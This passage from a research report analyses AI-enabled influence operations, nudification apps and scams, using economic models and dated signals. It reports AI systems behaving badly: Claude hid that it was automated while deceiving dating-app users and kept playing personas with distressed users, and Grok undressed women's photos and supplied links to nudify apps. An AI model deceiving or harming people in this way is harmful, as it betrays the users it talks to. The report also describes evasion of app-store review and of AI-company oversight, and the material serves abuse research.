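| Russian-run radio in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Daily broadcasts | 4 |

The amount of material an operation produces does not predict its rating. The agency with 8,913 articles ranked below one person in Bangladesh using a script, and the radio operation reached further because it already had a station. Even an operation rated 4 can get little engagement. The Argentine campaign earned that rating because regional news sites published some of its articles, but its typical Facebook posts drew fewer than ten reactions.

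OpenAI found something close to a natural experiment in the Rybar case. An operator used one prompt to generate seven tweets, and six of them later appeared on different X accounts. One received more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another received 57 views on an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six tweets are a small sample and their wording differed, but wording alone seems unlikely to explain a more than 2,600-fold difference in views.

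A Chinese campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi drew few views. It apparently went ahead without ChatGPT, which had refused to help plan it. OpenAI found the campaign's videos on YouTube with no more than four views each, and its most-viewed cartoon on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user who had asked ChatGPT for help worked with Chinese law enforcement and described a wider programme with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

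These figures probably leave out some successful operations, because companies can report only the ones they catch. Anthropic also stopped several operations before they had time to find an audience.

### Output without effect?

Influence operations meet the three tests of industrialisation if we treat content as their product. Another article costs almost nothing to produce. SIM farms, account merchants and agencies sell the parts that operators need, and operators return after bans. Anthropic found the Kenyan marketer after OpenAI told it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform.

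AI has lowered the cost of each attempt (c in the break-even formula) but has done little to raise the chance that an attempt succeeds (p), because success depends on an audience and audiences are still scarce. Some operators try to buy one. OpenAI found that a Facebook page posing as a Kenyan news outlet had previously been called "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators acquired it from someone else.

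A company that sells influence can make money without persuading anyone, because its income comes from client fees. Clients may see only a dashboard. The Malaysian platform's dashboard reported figures in the millions for one senior official, which Anthropic could not verify. Growth in this business would therefore be much better evidence of demand for influence than of its effect on voters.

Low view counts do not rule out an effect, because someone who sees many accounts agree may think an opinion is popular, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI measured changes in opinion. An operation that held long conversations with many real people would be a more worrying sign than any number of posts, because it could respond to each person's doubts. Anthropic found an early example linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group. The operators had Claude study about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram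 posts, then used it to impersonate him in live conversations with his contacts.

Operations against individuals do not need a large audience, so view counts would not reveal them. The Chinese user whom OpenAI banned described flooding X with false complaints about the dissident Hui Bo. The dissident's account was restricted in November 2025, though OpenAI could not confirm the cause. Such harassment takes separate work for each victim, but AI could make that work easier.

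### Dated signals

Pay-per-install was well established by August 2010, but nobody has dated its rise precisely. For Mirai, the rise in operators began in October 2016.

Infected computers:

- About 2005, before or early in the rise: a pay-per-install service begins trading under the first of its five brands.
- August 2010 to February 2011, during: services sell installs at published prices by country, and 12 of the 20 most common malware families use them.
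- August 2016, before: computers look up a future Mirai group's web addresses. Researchers could recognise this only afterwards.
- 30 September 2016, before: Mirai's author publishes the source code, about two weeks before copies overtake the original.
- October 2016 to February 2017, during: 33 groups of control servers and 48 password lists appear.

Fake accounts, whose sale was established by 2012:

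- June 2012 to April 2013, during: merchants hold stocks of accounts months before selling them.
- April 2013, during: advertised prices stay level after Twitter's mass suspension. This signal misled.
- July 2024 to July 2025, during: Telegram and WhatsApp verification prices rise in the month before national elections.

AI-run influence operations, taking mid-2025 as the start of large-scale output:

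- February 2023, before: journalists describe a surveillance vendor's brochure offering fake accounts.
- June to July 2025, before or early in the rise: a French agency's network of fake sites and accounts takes shape within weeks.
- December 2025 to August 2026, during: Anthropic finds operations producing thousands of items, most of which attract little or no real engagement. As a sign of effect, the volume of output misled.
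- June 2026, during: Anthropic finds more than 255 synthetic accounts in a surveillance vendor's pilot project, before any known use.

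## Nudification apps

Nudification apps began by making fake nude images, and many now make sexual videos too. Spammers and robocallers had to persuade the people they contacted, but these apps' customers pay the operator and the harm falls on someone else, usually a woman or girl who does not know it is happening. In the break-even formula, N is the number of visitors, p is the share who pay, v is what each paying visitor spends, and c is the cost of attracting a visitor and making the images. The person in the photograph is not the customer, so they cannot lower p by being careful, the way people can defeat spam by ignoring it.

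### From one program to a market

People have used AI to make fake sexual images of women since 2017, according to *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025). DeepNude, released in June 2019, made this a product that cost about $50. Its anonymous creator withdrew it within days, after journalists wrote about it. It worked only on women's bodies because its training images showed only women, according to the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026).

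In 2020, after the first supplier was gone, bots on the messaging service Telegram made fake nudes inside a chat. Sensity, a company that monitored deepfakes, reported in October that users had publicly shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women by the end of July.

The larger change came with open image models, which anyone can download, modify and run. In *A Revealing Picture*, a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, Lakatos (2023) called them the main reason for the growth that followed. Operators could now make realistic images cheaply, and customers no longer had to run a model themselves.

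Lakatos counted the posts and comments on Reddit and X that linked to 34 websites and 52 Telegram channels offering the service. There were 1,280 in 2022 and more than 32,100 in the first nine months of 2023, a 25-fold increase. The comparison probably exaggerates the growth, because Lakatos seems to have drawn up the list in 2023 and would have missed any services that had closed by then. But even if the true count for 2022 was five times higher, links would still have increased fivefold. In September 2023 the 34 websites had 24 million unique visitors, and the Telegram groups had at least a million users.

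Anyone with a social media search tool could have counted these links each month in early 2023. Lakatos published the figures on 8 December, when the rise was already well under way.

### What the sites charged and whom they paid

Lakatos also found many features of an ordinary online shop: free trials, payment through PayPal and Stripe, sign-in with an existing social media account, and free credits for customers who referred others. Prices ran from $1.99 for a single credit to $299 for a package that let other software use the service. That package was an early sign of a support service, because it let one operator supply another.

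Gibson and colleagues measured the trade more carefully in July 2024. They took lists from campaign groups and from articles that ranked the apps, and found 24 sites, four of which had already disappeared. Two researchers examined the first ten of the remaining sites separately to check that they recorded the same things. For ethical reasons they uploaded no photographs, so their results describe what the sites advertised rather than what they delivered. Of the 20 sites:

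- 19 specialised in undressing women;
- 10 mentioned, at least in their terms of service, that users needed the consent of the person shown;
- 12 offered sign-in through Google, four through Discord and three through Apple;
- 17 accepted cryptocurrency, eight PayPal and seven credit cards;
- eight had affiliate programmes, and the six that published their rates paid 25% to 50% of revenue;
- five sold access to their image generator so that others could build their own services on it.

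On the cheapest paid plans, images cost $0.31 on average and ranged from $0.06 to $1.00. One of the 20 sites employed people to make the images with AI tools and charged $20 per image, about 65 times the average. That gap is the best available measure of how much automation lowered the cost per target.

The commission rates also hint at operators' unpublished costs. A site that pays half its revenue in commissions can survive only if its other costs are less than the remaining half, about 15 cents an image at the average price. Spam-advertised pharmacies paid their promoters a similar share.

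### Traffic and revenue

Later estimates of traffic are hard to compare, as the table shows.

| Period | Sites counted | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 34 services | 24 million unique visitors |
| October 2025 | Ten leading sites | Over 10 million visits |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | The ten largest of 181 | 161 million visits, or about 54 million a month |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | All 181 | 40 million unique visitors a month |
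| October 2026 | Ten most-visited sites | Over 38 million visits |

The 2023 figure comes from Lakatos, and the two for the winter of 2025–26 come from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. The October figures come from Mantzarlis (2025), *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, and Mantzarlis (2026), *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, both published by Indicator, which investigates online deception.

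These traffic totals are probably not comparable. Together they would imply that visits to the ten largest sites grew more than fivefold in two months and then fell by almost a third, and both changes are unlikely. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue included face-swapping and general image-editing tools that lacked safeguards, which probably explains much of the difference. Indicator's two figures suggest that traffic almost quadrupled in a year, but its list of sites may also have changed. The most reliable comparison is Mantzarlis's from within 2025, which found that visits to the ten sites grew by only 4% in six months. Monthly totals based on a fixed definition would be more useful for forecasting than any of these figures.

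The number of sites also overstates the number of sellers. When the Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 busy sites, it found at least 12 clusters of web addresses that shared a browser icon, which strongly suggests common ownership.

Lakatos and Mantzarlis (2025) published the first estimate of the trade's overall revenue in July 2025, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*. They reviewed 85 websites by hand and combined their findings with data from outside services. Indicator summarised the result as up to $36 million a year. At $0.31 an image, that maximum would pay for about 116 million images, though customers who buy bundles may not use all their credits.

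One operator claims in its advertising to have paid affiliates $2.6 million in commissions at rates of up to 40%, which would imply at least $6.5 million in sales. Patane could not verify the claim in *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a 2026 report for Graphika, and the operator has an obvious reason to impress new affiliates. If the claim is true, industry sales in the tens of millions of dollars are plausible.

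*Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) cites a far larger figure from the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, which found that Apple and Google had made $3.9 billion from such apps. That total includes Grok, a general-purpose chatbot whose subscribers pay for many other things, so it is a poor measure of the market for nudification.

### The value chain, and what happened under pressure

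An operator starts with an open image model or rents a generator from another operator. It then needs a web address, hosting, a way to attract visitors and a way to take payments. Each step relies on outside suppliers, several of which have come under pressure.

**Payment.** In 2023 some operators sold credits through crowdfunding sites, possibly to avoid notice by card companies. By July 2024 five of the 20 sites that Gibson and colleagues studied accepted only cryptocurrency, and four offered discounts of 10% to 20% for using it. The discounts suggest that taking cards had become expensive or risky. In 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found sites that passed card payments through a cryptocurrency intermediary. One site with more than a million visitors a month recruited "dealers" to collect money through their personal accounts, much as money mules do in bank fraud, and promised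 them $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

Spammers in 2010 had no such alternative, so a few banks were a choke point for them. Pressure on card payments has made nudification less convenient to sell, but it has not cut off operators' income. Dealer recruitment is still worth monitoring, because operators have to advertise for dealers.

**Adverts and promotion.** Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued a company behind a network of nudification apps and announced new enforcement measures, according to Indicator's *Exposing nudifier and undress apps*. But Mantzarlis still counted at least 9,156 adverts for 11 tools on Meta's platforms between 10 September and early December 2025, and more than 25,000 over the year. Patane found that advertisers had replaced explicit words with vague phrases and censored pictures, and sent people through harmless-looking web addresses. One network of Facebook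 pages advertised four services, so it may have been for hire.

Operators also used fake accounts. Patane traced about 45,000 accounts on X that had promoted a single service since April 2025, posting more than 74,000 times by the end of February 2026. The Cambridge index lists the price of verifying an X account as ten cents, so the whole network would have cost about $4,500. The posts Patane examined got little or no engagement, much like those from the AI-run influence operations.

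Adverts are easy to count but bring in few visitors. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that display adverts supplied 2.7% of visits to the ten largest sites and social media 3.6%. Search engines supplied 25%, and more than half of visits were direct, from people who already knew the address. Some of those people may first have seen an advert, so adverts probably lead to more visits than these figures show.

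The Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudification apps in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026. By June the same searches returned none, evidently because the stores had acted. A month later San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*). Sherman then described a *Wired* investigation that uncovered a network of more than 400 apps that could make nudified images. Many had been presented as ordinary AI tools, so an empty search result was poor evidence that the apps were gone.

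A few companies supply much of the hosting, web addresses and sign-in that nudification sites use. Lakatos and Mantzarlis found that Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites, and that 53 offered sign-in through Google. In the 2026 sample, Cloudflare served 104 of 181 sites and one registrar had sold 65 of the web addresses. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue does not suggest that these companies knew what they were supporting. It argues that a few of them could disrupt much of the trade, but that they would have to act together because operators can move quickly to another supplier. Nobody has yet tested whether this would work.

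Courts and prosecutors have mostly pursued sites instead. San Francisco sued the operators of 16 websites in August 2024 and had sued the operators of 22 nudification services by February 2026, according to *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026). Some sites have closed, but this is weak evidence that lawsuits work, since four of the 24 sites that Gibson and colleagues identified had gone offline before the first suit. Another service, which a teenager has sued, had 1.98 million visits to its main address in October 2025, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025.

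In September 2026 Manhattan's district attorney seized the web addresses of 12 sites that hosted deepfake sexual videos of more than 1,200 people (Greig (2026), in *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*). Pages can still appear in search results after their web addresses are taken down. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found such results for 26 members. They also found that operators use public figures to attract customers. For 22 members, there were pages that placed a link to a nudification tool beside the member's biography or portrait.

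One large model-sharing site tightened its rules on sexual content, which the news outlet 404 Media called a major blow to the trade. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) notes that researchers have not yet measured whether the change reduced the number of apps. Models already downloaded still work, and much of the abuse involves no seller. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) reports on 24,105 AI-made sexual images collected over 41 days from one anonymous message board, where users make them for each other, mostly with open models. The main targets had shifted from celebrities to private individuals.

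### The Grok episode

In late 2025, X users began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to undress them. This made most of the value chain unnecessary, because X already had the audience, the model and the photographs. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Most came between the end of December and 11 January.

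Grok's developer, xAI, limited access to paying users on 9 January and added safeguards against undressing on 14 January. Requests fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. These figures count requests, not images, and fading publicity may explain some of the decline. Still, xAI's changes worked faster than any lawsuit against a website, because users could not take the feature elsewhere.

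Thousands of people were still asking for such images in March, and Patane found that Grok answered some users' questions about undressing apps with names and links. By the three tests, the episode was not an industry, because no separate suppliers were involved and the main abuse stopped when xAI acted. But it did show how many people would make such images if doing so were free and took one sentence.

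### Harm, laws and the EU ban

Reports from schools arrived while nudification apps were already on the rise. 404 Media describes the arrest in 2023 of two middle-school pupils accused of making AI nudes of classmates aged 12 and 13. Such arrests became public one at a time, and there seems to be no national police count that separates nudification from other offences. Surveys give a better idea of scale, but they came later. *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers* cites a survey by the child-safety group Thorn in which 6% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they had been targets. In a Save the Children survey in Spain, one in five young people said they had been targeted before they turned 18. The difference may be due more to the questions and samples than to the countries.

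Since July 2025, Britain has required sites with pornographic content to check users' ages. In April 2026, two of the 163 nudification sites accessible from Britain did so. Britain and the United States now also require platforms to remove intimate AI images within 48 hours, but Shultz and colleagues object that such rules apply only after the harm has happened.

On 2 December 2026, the European Union began to apply a ban on AI systems that make realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

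That morning Mantzarlis and a colleague could still reach nine of the ten most-visited sites when connecting from Germany and Italy. Together, the ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The one they could not reach, whose terms placed it under Estonian law, appeared to have been taken down, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). Indicator's reporters also tested ten sites with an AI-generated photograph, to avoid harming anyone. None rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The test does not prove that the sites would break the law with a photograph of a real person, because an AI-generated person cannot refuse consent. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need a lawful way to test the sites with donated photographs.

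One day's results cannot show whether the ban will work. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that the Commission has also asked both app stores, Google Search and Meta how they keep these tools off their services. Of these, search may matter most for nudification websites, since it brings them about ten times as many visits as display adverts do.

DeepNude went on sale four years before the 2023 arrests, five years before San Francisco's first lawsuit and more than seven years before the EU ban. Like cheap phone calls in the 1990s, it came too early to show when the abuse would grow. The referral links were a more timely sign. They were multiplying in the same year as the arrests, which gave schools little warning but could have given legislators three years' notice.

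### Dated signals

This section takes early 2023 as the start of the rise and places the signals below relative to that date. If the rise began with the Telegram bots of 2020, DeepNude was the only signal that came before it.

- June 2019, before: DeepNude goes on sale for about $50, and its creator soon withdraws it.
- July 2020, before: Telegram users have shared fake nudes of more than 100,000 women.
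- Late 2022, before: people begin publishing modified image models that reproduce real people's likenesses.
- January to September 2023, during: referral links reach 25 times their 2022 total.
- 2023, during: police arrest pupils over AI nudes of classmates.
- December 2023, during: Graphika reports mainstream payment options, sign-in buttons and access for resale.
- July 2024, during: the average image costs $0.31, and eight of 20 sites pay affiliates.
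- August 2024, during: San Francisco files its first lawsuit.
- January to March 2026, during: requests to Grok fall sharply after xAI adds safeguards. As a sign of falling demand, this misled.
- June 2026, during: app store searches no longer find the apps. This signal misled.
- December 2026, during: the EU ban begins to apply, with nine of the ten largest sites still online.

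## AI-assisted scams

Scammers could contact millions of people cheaply long before language models, but the conversations that followed were expensive. Someone running a romance or investment scam has to hold a stranger's interest for weeks, in the stranger's own language, before asking for money. According to The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud*, staffing limited how many people a scam network could work on at once. Scammers therefore had to be selective about whom they talked to.

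### Why scammers say they are from Nigeria

In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) examines why email scammers mention Nigeria when they could easily claim to be from somewhere else. By 2011, Google suggested "Nigerian scam" to anyone who typed "Nigeria", yet 51% of the emails in one online collection of scams named Nigeria, and a further 34% named another West African country.

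His explanation is that the first email costs almost nothing to send, but every reply starts a correspondence that takes up a person's time. That time is wasted when people see through the story or lose their nerve before they pay, as many do. A believable email would bring in more victims, but also far more of these dropouts. An absurd email keeps most of them from replying.

Herley puts this into a formula. Let d be the share of people who would pay, G the net gain from each of them, and C the cost of each failed attempt. Talking to everyone is profitable only if

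d > C / (G + C)

If one person in 100 would pay, approaching everyone is profitable only when the gain from a payer is more than 99 times the cost of a failure. Otherwise the scammer must guess who will pay, and the guesses matter more as payers become rarer. Herley considers a scammer who, given one payer and one non-payer, can tell which is which 90% of the time. If one person in ten would pay and the gain is nine times the cost of a failure, this scammer earns most by approaching 82% of the payers and 18% of everyone else. If only one in 100,000 would pay and the gain is 20 times the cost, the best strategy reaches about 1% of the payers, because finding the rest would cost too much.

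Herley did not test this by sending emails with different wording, and some scammers may simply have copied others' messages. But the formula shows what to expect if C, the cost of an attack, falls. Herley writes that when an attack costs nothing, as in his example of spam, any scam with some paying victims makes a profit, and the attacker has no reason to limit the number of attacks.

Language models could greatly reduce the cost of conversing with scam targets. If the cost of each correspondence falls from $200 in labour to 50 cents, a scam that takes $2,000 from each victim breaks even when one in 4,000 people who reply pays, instead of one in ten. Scammers could then afford to open with a plausible story and talk at length with sceptics, so the public would lose a useful warning sign, the implausible opening.

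Automated conversation also weakens a defence that Herley recommended, which was to feed scammers plausible targets who would never pay. Hobbyists called scam-baiters already did this by hand. The defence works by wasting the scammer's time, so it does much less damage when software handles the conversation.

### A dating service staffed mostly by AI

Anthropic reported the clearest case of automated conversation. It found that a Chinese app studio had used Claude both to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and the traffic came to about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 per user. If the personas wrote all of those messages, the studio would have needed about 350 people to replace them, each typing one message a minute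 for eight hours every day.

A user in the United States went through these steps:

1. The user swiped through profiles, of which about three-quarters were AI personas and the rest real people. Nothing distinguished them.
2. After a match, Claude took the conversation through a fixed series of stages. Its instructions were never to reveal that it was automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls.
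3. Matching and messaging used up an allowance, which the user refilled by buying coins in the app.
4. The studio's software invented likes and visitors to keep the user interested, and recorded which users had begun to suspect a bot.
5. Real people on the app held live video calls and followed users on social media, which made the whole service look authentic.

The real people were gig workers whom the studio recruited by invitation and paid by the message, video call or follow. They hardly had to write, because a small model from another company suggested three replies to each message and the worker tapped one. The same model scored faces for attractiveness and screened photos and voice recordings, while a third model produced profile pictures. The studio accessed Claude through resellers, so each AI company saw at most its own part of the operation.

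No single conversation showed the fraud. Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, in which a user knows that the character is artificial. This service was deceptive because it claimed that its members were human and sold coins to people who believed it, neither of which was visible in the chat. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few cases, including some in which users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but continued to play the part.

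Apple and Google also had an incomplete view of the operation. Part of the apps' interface switched on only during store review. The studio could hide the page that sent payments to outside processors, and it varied the names in the code so that the stores' similarity checks would not link the apps. To recognise the operation, someone had to connect the chats with the apps, the payments and the advertising. An AI company can do part of this by looking for many accounts that run the same script, but it cannot see what users were told before they began to chat.

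The usual romance scam builds up to one large demand, but this business brings in a little at a time by selling coins. This means v in the break-even formula can be small, and such a business might not be profitable with human staff on every chat. The network meets the tests of falling cost per target and separate suppliers. Anthropic did not publish the studio's revenue or the number of users who bought coins, so it is unclear how profitable the network was. It is also not publicly known whether the network resumed after Anthropic banned its accounts, though running more than 20 versions of one app would help it withstand the loss of some of them.

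### A bot for other scammers

Eight months before the April case, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) described a Telegram bot for people running romance scams, with more than 10,000 users a month. Users could, for example, ask it to compliment a potential victim or improve a profile picture. The bot gave access to several AI models and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. Its operator wrote mainly in Chinese and offered languages for targets in the United States, Japan and Korea.

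The bot was a support centre that made each conversation quicker, but its customers still had to run the conversations themselves. The dating studio was a profit centre, and the dating apps handled most conversations without a person.

Anthropic considers the dating network a much larger operation, but the published numbers measure different things. If only half of the bot's users were active scammers and each wrote to five people a month, they would have reached 25,000 people, about as many as the studio reached in two weeks. The bot was also much easier for a forecaster to find, because it had to attract customers. An independent researcher noticed it and told Anthropic about it.

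Other suppliers in the 2025 report also used AI. One operator sold access to a site that checked and resold stolen payment cards, another sold synthetic identities, and a third used Claude to sort data from infected computers and build profiles of their owners. All three supported steps that come before or after the conversation with a victim.

### Scam compounds

Much of the labour behind large scams comes from compounds, which are guarded sites in countries such as Cambodia and Myanmar where workers, many of them trafficked, run frauds in shifts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes one in Myanmar whose staff used ChatGPT to write to victims, organise schedules, assign desks and dormitory places, and manage accounts. Some also asked about the criminal penalties for online scams.

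A second scam centre, probably in Cambodia, sent Americans text messages inviting them to WhatsApp groups about investing. A newcomer would find half a dozen people in lively discussion, one posing as an expert and the others as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers wrote the whole conversation in Chinese and used ChatGPT to translate it in one go, so they did not need several English-speaking actors.

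In February 2026 OpenAI described a partly automated scam, also very likely from Cambodia, that it named "Date Bait". The operators bought social media adverts for a fake dating agency and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. Anyone who clicked met an AI chatbot that played a flirtatious receptionist, asked what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, and passed him on to Telegram. There, human workers using ChatGPT took over, alongside more automation. A "mentor" pressed the victim to pay for a series of tasks, such as buying a VIP card or putting down a hotel deposit, ending with the largest demand, which the operators called the "kill".

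The chatbot filtered out unlikely victims, which is the purpose Herley attributed to absurd scam emails. The operation spent almost nothing on the men who lost interest, and paid staff dealt with those who kept talking. It still had departments for lead generation, reception and supervision, and it used ChatGPT to write daily reports listing each victim, the staff assigned to him and the sum they hoped to extract. OpenAI thought the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. Workers' messages implied that it took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

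Another Cambodian operation targeted people who had already been scammed. Herley had suggested that such people might be more likely to fall for an offer to recover their money. OpenAI found the scammers posing as at least six law firms, and as the FBI's complaints centre, to sell "recovery" services. They used ChatGPT to make a fake bar association card, but they asked it for translation most often.

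Cheap or forced labour may slow the move to full automation. A compound that pays its workers little or nothing saves less by replacing them than the dating studio would have saved on 350 salaries.

### The suppliers behind the compounds

Scam compounds buy much of what they need. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) reported in October 2024 that it had found more than ten suppliers of deepfake software serving scam groups in Southeast Asia, and that underground markets were moving to Telegram. Face-swapping software makes workers more convincing by letting them appear on video calls as the person in a stolen photograph, but each call still needs a worker.

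The best-known marketplace was Huione Guarantee, which operated through Telegram. It held each buyer's payment in escrow until the seller delivered, so that criminals who did not know each other could trade.

Huione's history also shows that public evidence can take time to interpret. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) traces cryptocurrency payments, which anyone can inspect on a public ledger. Chainalysis first estimated illicit cryptocurrency payments of all kinds in 2023 at $24.2 billion, then raised the estimate to $46.1 billion a year later. Much of the increase came from payments that were already visible but that Chainalysis had not yet linked to groups such as Huione's vendors, who supplied infrastructure and laundering.

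Telegram removed the marketplace's channels in May 2025, and many sellers moved to rival markets. Targeting the escrow service was a less effective way to disrupt the trade than it first appeared. A marketplace is easier to replace than the banks that process payments for spam-advertised goods, because its sellers can take their customers with them.

Money laundering has also grown into a large supply business. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports Chainalysis' estimate that Chinese-language laundering networks grew from a handful of active wallets a few years earlier to nearly 1,800 in 2025, when they handled $16.1 billion. Part of that money comes from crimes other than scams. DIGIT adds that Chainalysis found separate suppliers of phishing software and personal data. In testimony to the US Senate, Burns Koven (2026) of Chainalysis argued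 that payment records can reveal the key parts of this supply chain and where to disrupt it. A count of suppliers' wallets is a promising indicator because scammers must pay for some services before they can defraud anyone, while laundering is a poorer one because it begins after the victim has paid.

### Cloned voices and fake video calls

Some of the most striking cases have involved faked voices and faces. In 2019 criminals reportedly used software to imitate the voice of a German chief executive and persuaded the head of a British energy firm to transfer €220,000. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup transferred about $25 million after a video meeting in which the other participants, including the chief financial officer, were deepfakes. Police believed the criminals had prepared the videos beforehand.

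Both were targeted attacks in Herley's sense. The criminals had to learn who could authorise payments and whom that person would obey. A $25 million payment can cover a lot of research. Neither case shows that such calls had become cheap enough to make in large numbers.

Voice cloning of relatives comes closer to a mass business. The FBI's figures for AI-related fraud include calls in which criminals use a cloned voice to pose as a family member in distress, according to AARP (2026), an American organisation for older people. A criminal can use much the same story on every family, but still needs a recording of someone's voice and must know who that person's relatives are. The cost of getting this information, rather than the quality of the voice, probably determines how far this fraud can spread.

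In April 2026, the dating studio used Claude for conversation and another model for pictures, but it still paid people to appear on live video, either because they were more convincing than live deepfakes or because they were cheaper. If operations like this one stopped recruiting people for video calls, that would suggest that live deepfakes had become good and cheap enough to replace them.

### What the loss figures count

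The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. It tracked AI separately for the first time, and 22,364 complaints (2% of the total) referred to AI, with losses of $893 million (4% of all losses), according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*.

The average AI-related complaint involved about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints, but this does not show that AI makes scams more lucrative. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams made up $632 million of the AI total. Such scams take large sums with or without AI. Scammers using AI also do not seem to have singled out older people. AARP puts older people's AI-related losses at $352 million, or 39% of the total, and people aged 60 and over bore 37% of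 losses from all the crimes reported to the centre.

The larger problem is that the count depends on what victims noticed. Victims have no reason to mention AI if they never learned that a dating match was a chatbot, or that a human scammer used ChatGPT to translate. The FBI acknowledged that its figure might be too low, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls it "a floor, not a ceiling". Some complaints may be included wrongly, for instance if "AI" was only the name of a fake trading product. The category is also new, so there is no earlier year to compare it with.

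Chainalysis classes a scam as AI-linked if its cryptocurrency wallets have links to known sellers of AI tools. These scams took an average of $3.2 million per operation, compared with $719,000 for the rest, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*. Tom's Hardware's *Report estimates $17 billion worth of Bitcoin was stolen in 2025 alone* puts their daily revenue at $4,838, compared with $518 for the others, and The Next Web puts their daily transfers at 35.1, compared with 3.89. Dividing revenue by transfers gives about $138 per transfer for the AI-linked scams and $133 for the others. This is rough, since the figures may be different kinds of average, but it suggests that the AI-linked operations collected far more payments rather than larger ones.

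It is unclear how much of the difference in earnings AI caused, because big, well-organised operations are more likely to buy specialist tools and would probably earn more than others even without them. The method also misses scammers who use an ordinary chatbot subscription or pay by card.

| Measure | 2025 result | How it identifies AI | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI complaints | $893 million of $20.9 billion | The complaint refers to AI | Victims who did not notice AI or did not report |
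| Chainalysis | $3.2 million per AI-linked operation, $719,000 for others | The scam's wallets have links to sellers of AI tools | Ordinary chatbots, and payments outside cryptocurrency |

Neither method would be likely to pick up the dating-app network.

Growth estimates for cryptocurrency scams also depend on which totals are compared. Investment Executive's *Hey Grok, supercharge my crypto scam!* (2026) reports that Chainalysis had traced at least $14 billion for 2025 and expected the total to pass $17 billion as it identified more addresses. Chainalysis first estimated $9.9 billion for 2024 and later raised that to $12 billion. Comparing the $17 billion projection with the first 2024 estimate gives growth of 72%, while comparing the first estimates for each year, or the projection with the revised 2024 figure, gives about 41%.

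Adding these totals to the FBI's could count some losses twice. Thomson Reuters explains that the FBI counts losses victims report, while blockchain firms count those they can prove from payment records. It also cites research suggesting that 85% of fraud victims never report the crime.

### Old methods, faster

OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that scammers were mostly adding AI to existing methods. Every scam operation it had banned that year used AI mainly to work faster or on a larger scale, typically to translate text and write messages and social media posts. Its investigators divide scams into cold contact, emotional pressure and taking the victim's money. Fraudsters followed the same sequence in nineteenth-century letters and telegrams.

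There are good reasons to accept this view. Better writing doesn't put a message in front of anyone, and OpenAI judged in 2026 that a scam's method of distribution plays a significant part in its success, however much AI it uses. Nor does a chatbot collect the money, which still takes bank accounts, wallets and launderers. The public also gains from the same tools. OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it for fraud. (That comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because one check protects one person and one scam message can go to thousands.)

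Even the dating network fits OpenAI's finding that scammers use AI to speed up old methods, since websites with invented members existed before language models. But speeding up an old method can change the business, because scammers can profitably target more people as each conversation becomes cheaper. The finding therefore describes scammers' methods well but is a poor basis for predicting how many people they will reach.

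The 2026 cases add evidence that this cost was falling. In most of the operations that OpenAI described in 2025, a person still prompted the model and passed on its words. Date Bait automated the opening and parts of the later conversation, which OpenAI considered unusual. The dating studio automated most of its conversations from beginning to end. Two cases don't establish a trend, and AI companies find only the operations that use their own models, so groups running open models on their own computers could be more or less automated than these. The number of conversations per paid worker would measure the change directly, but outsiders could estimate it only from seized records or a company's investigation, as with the dating apps.

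### Dated signals

No data series shows when AI-assisted scams began to rise. This list uses early 2025 as the start, when OpenAI began publishing cases of scam networks that used its models, but the rise may have begun earlier.

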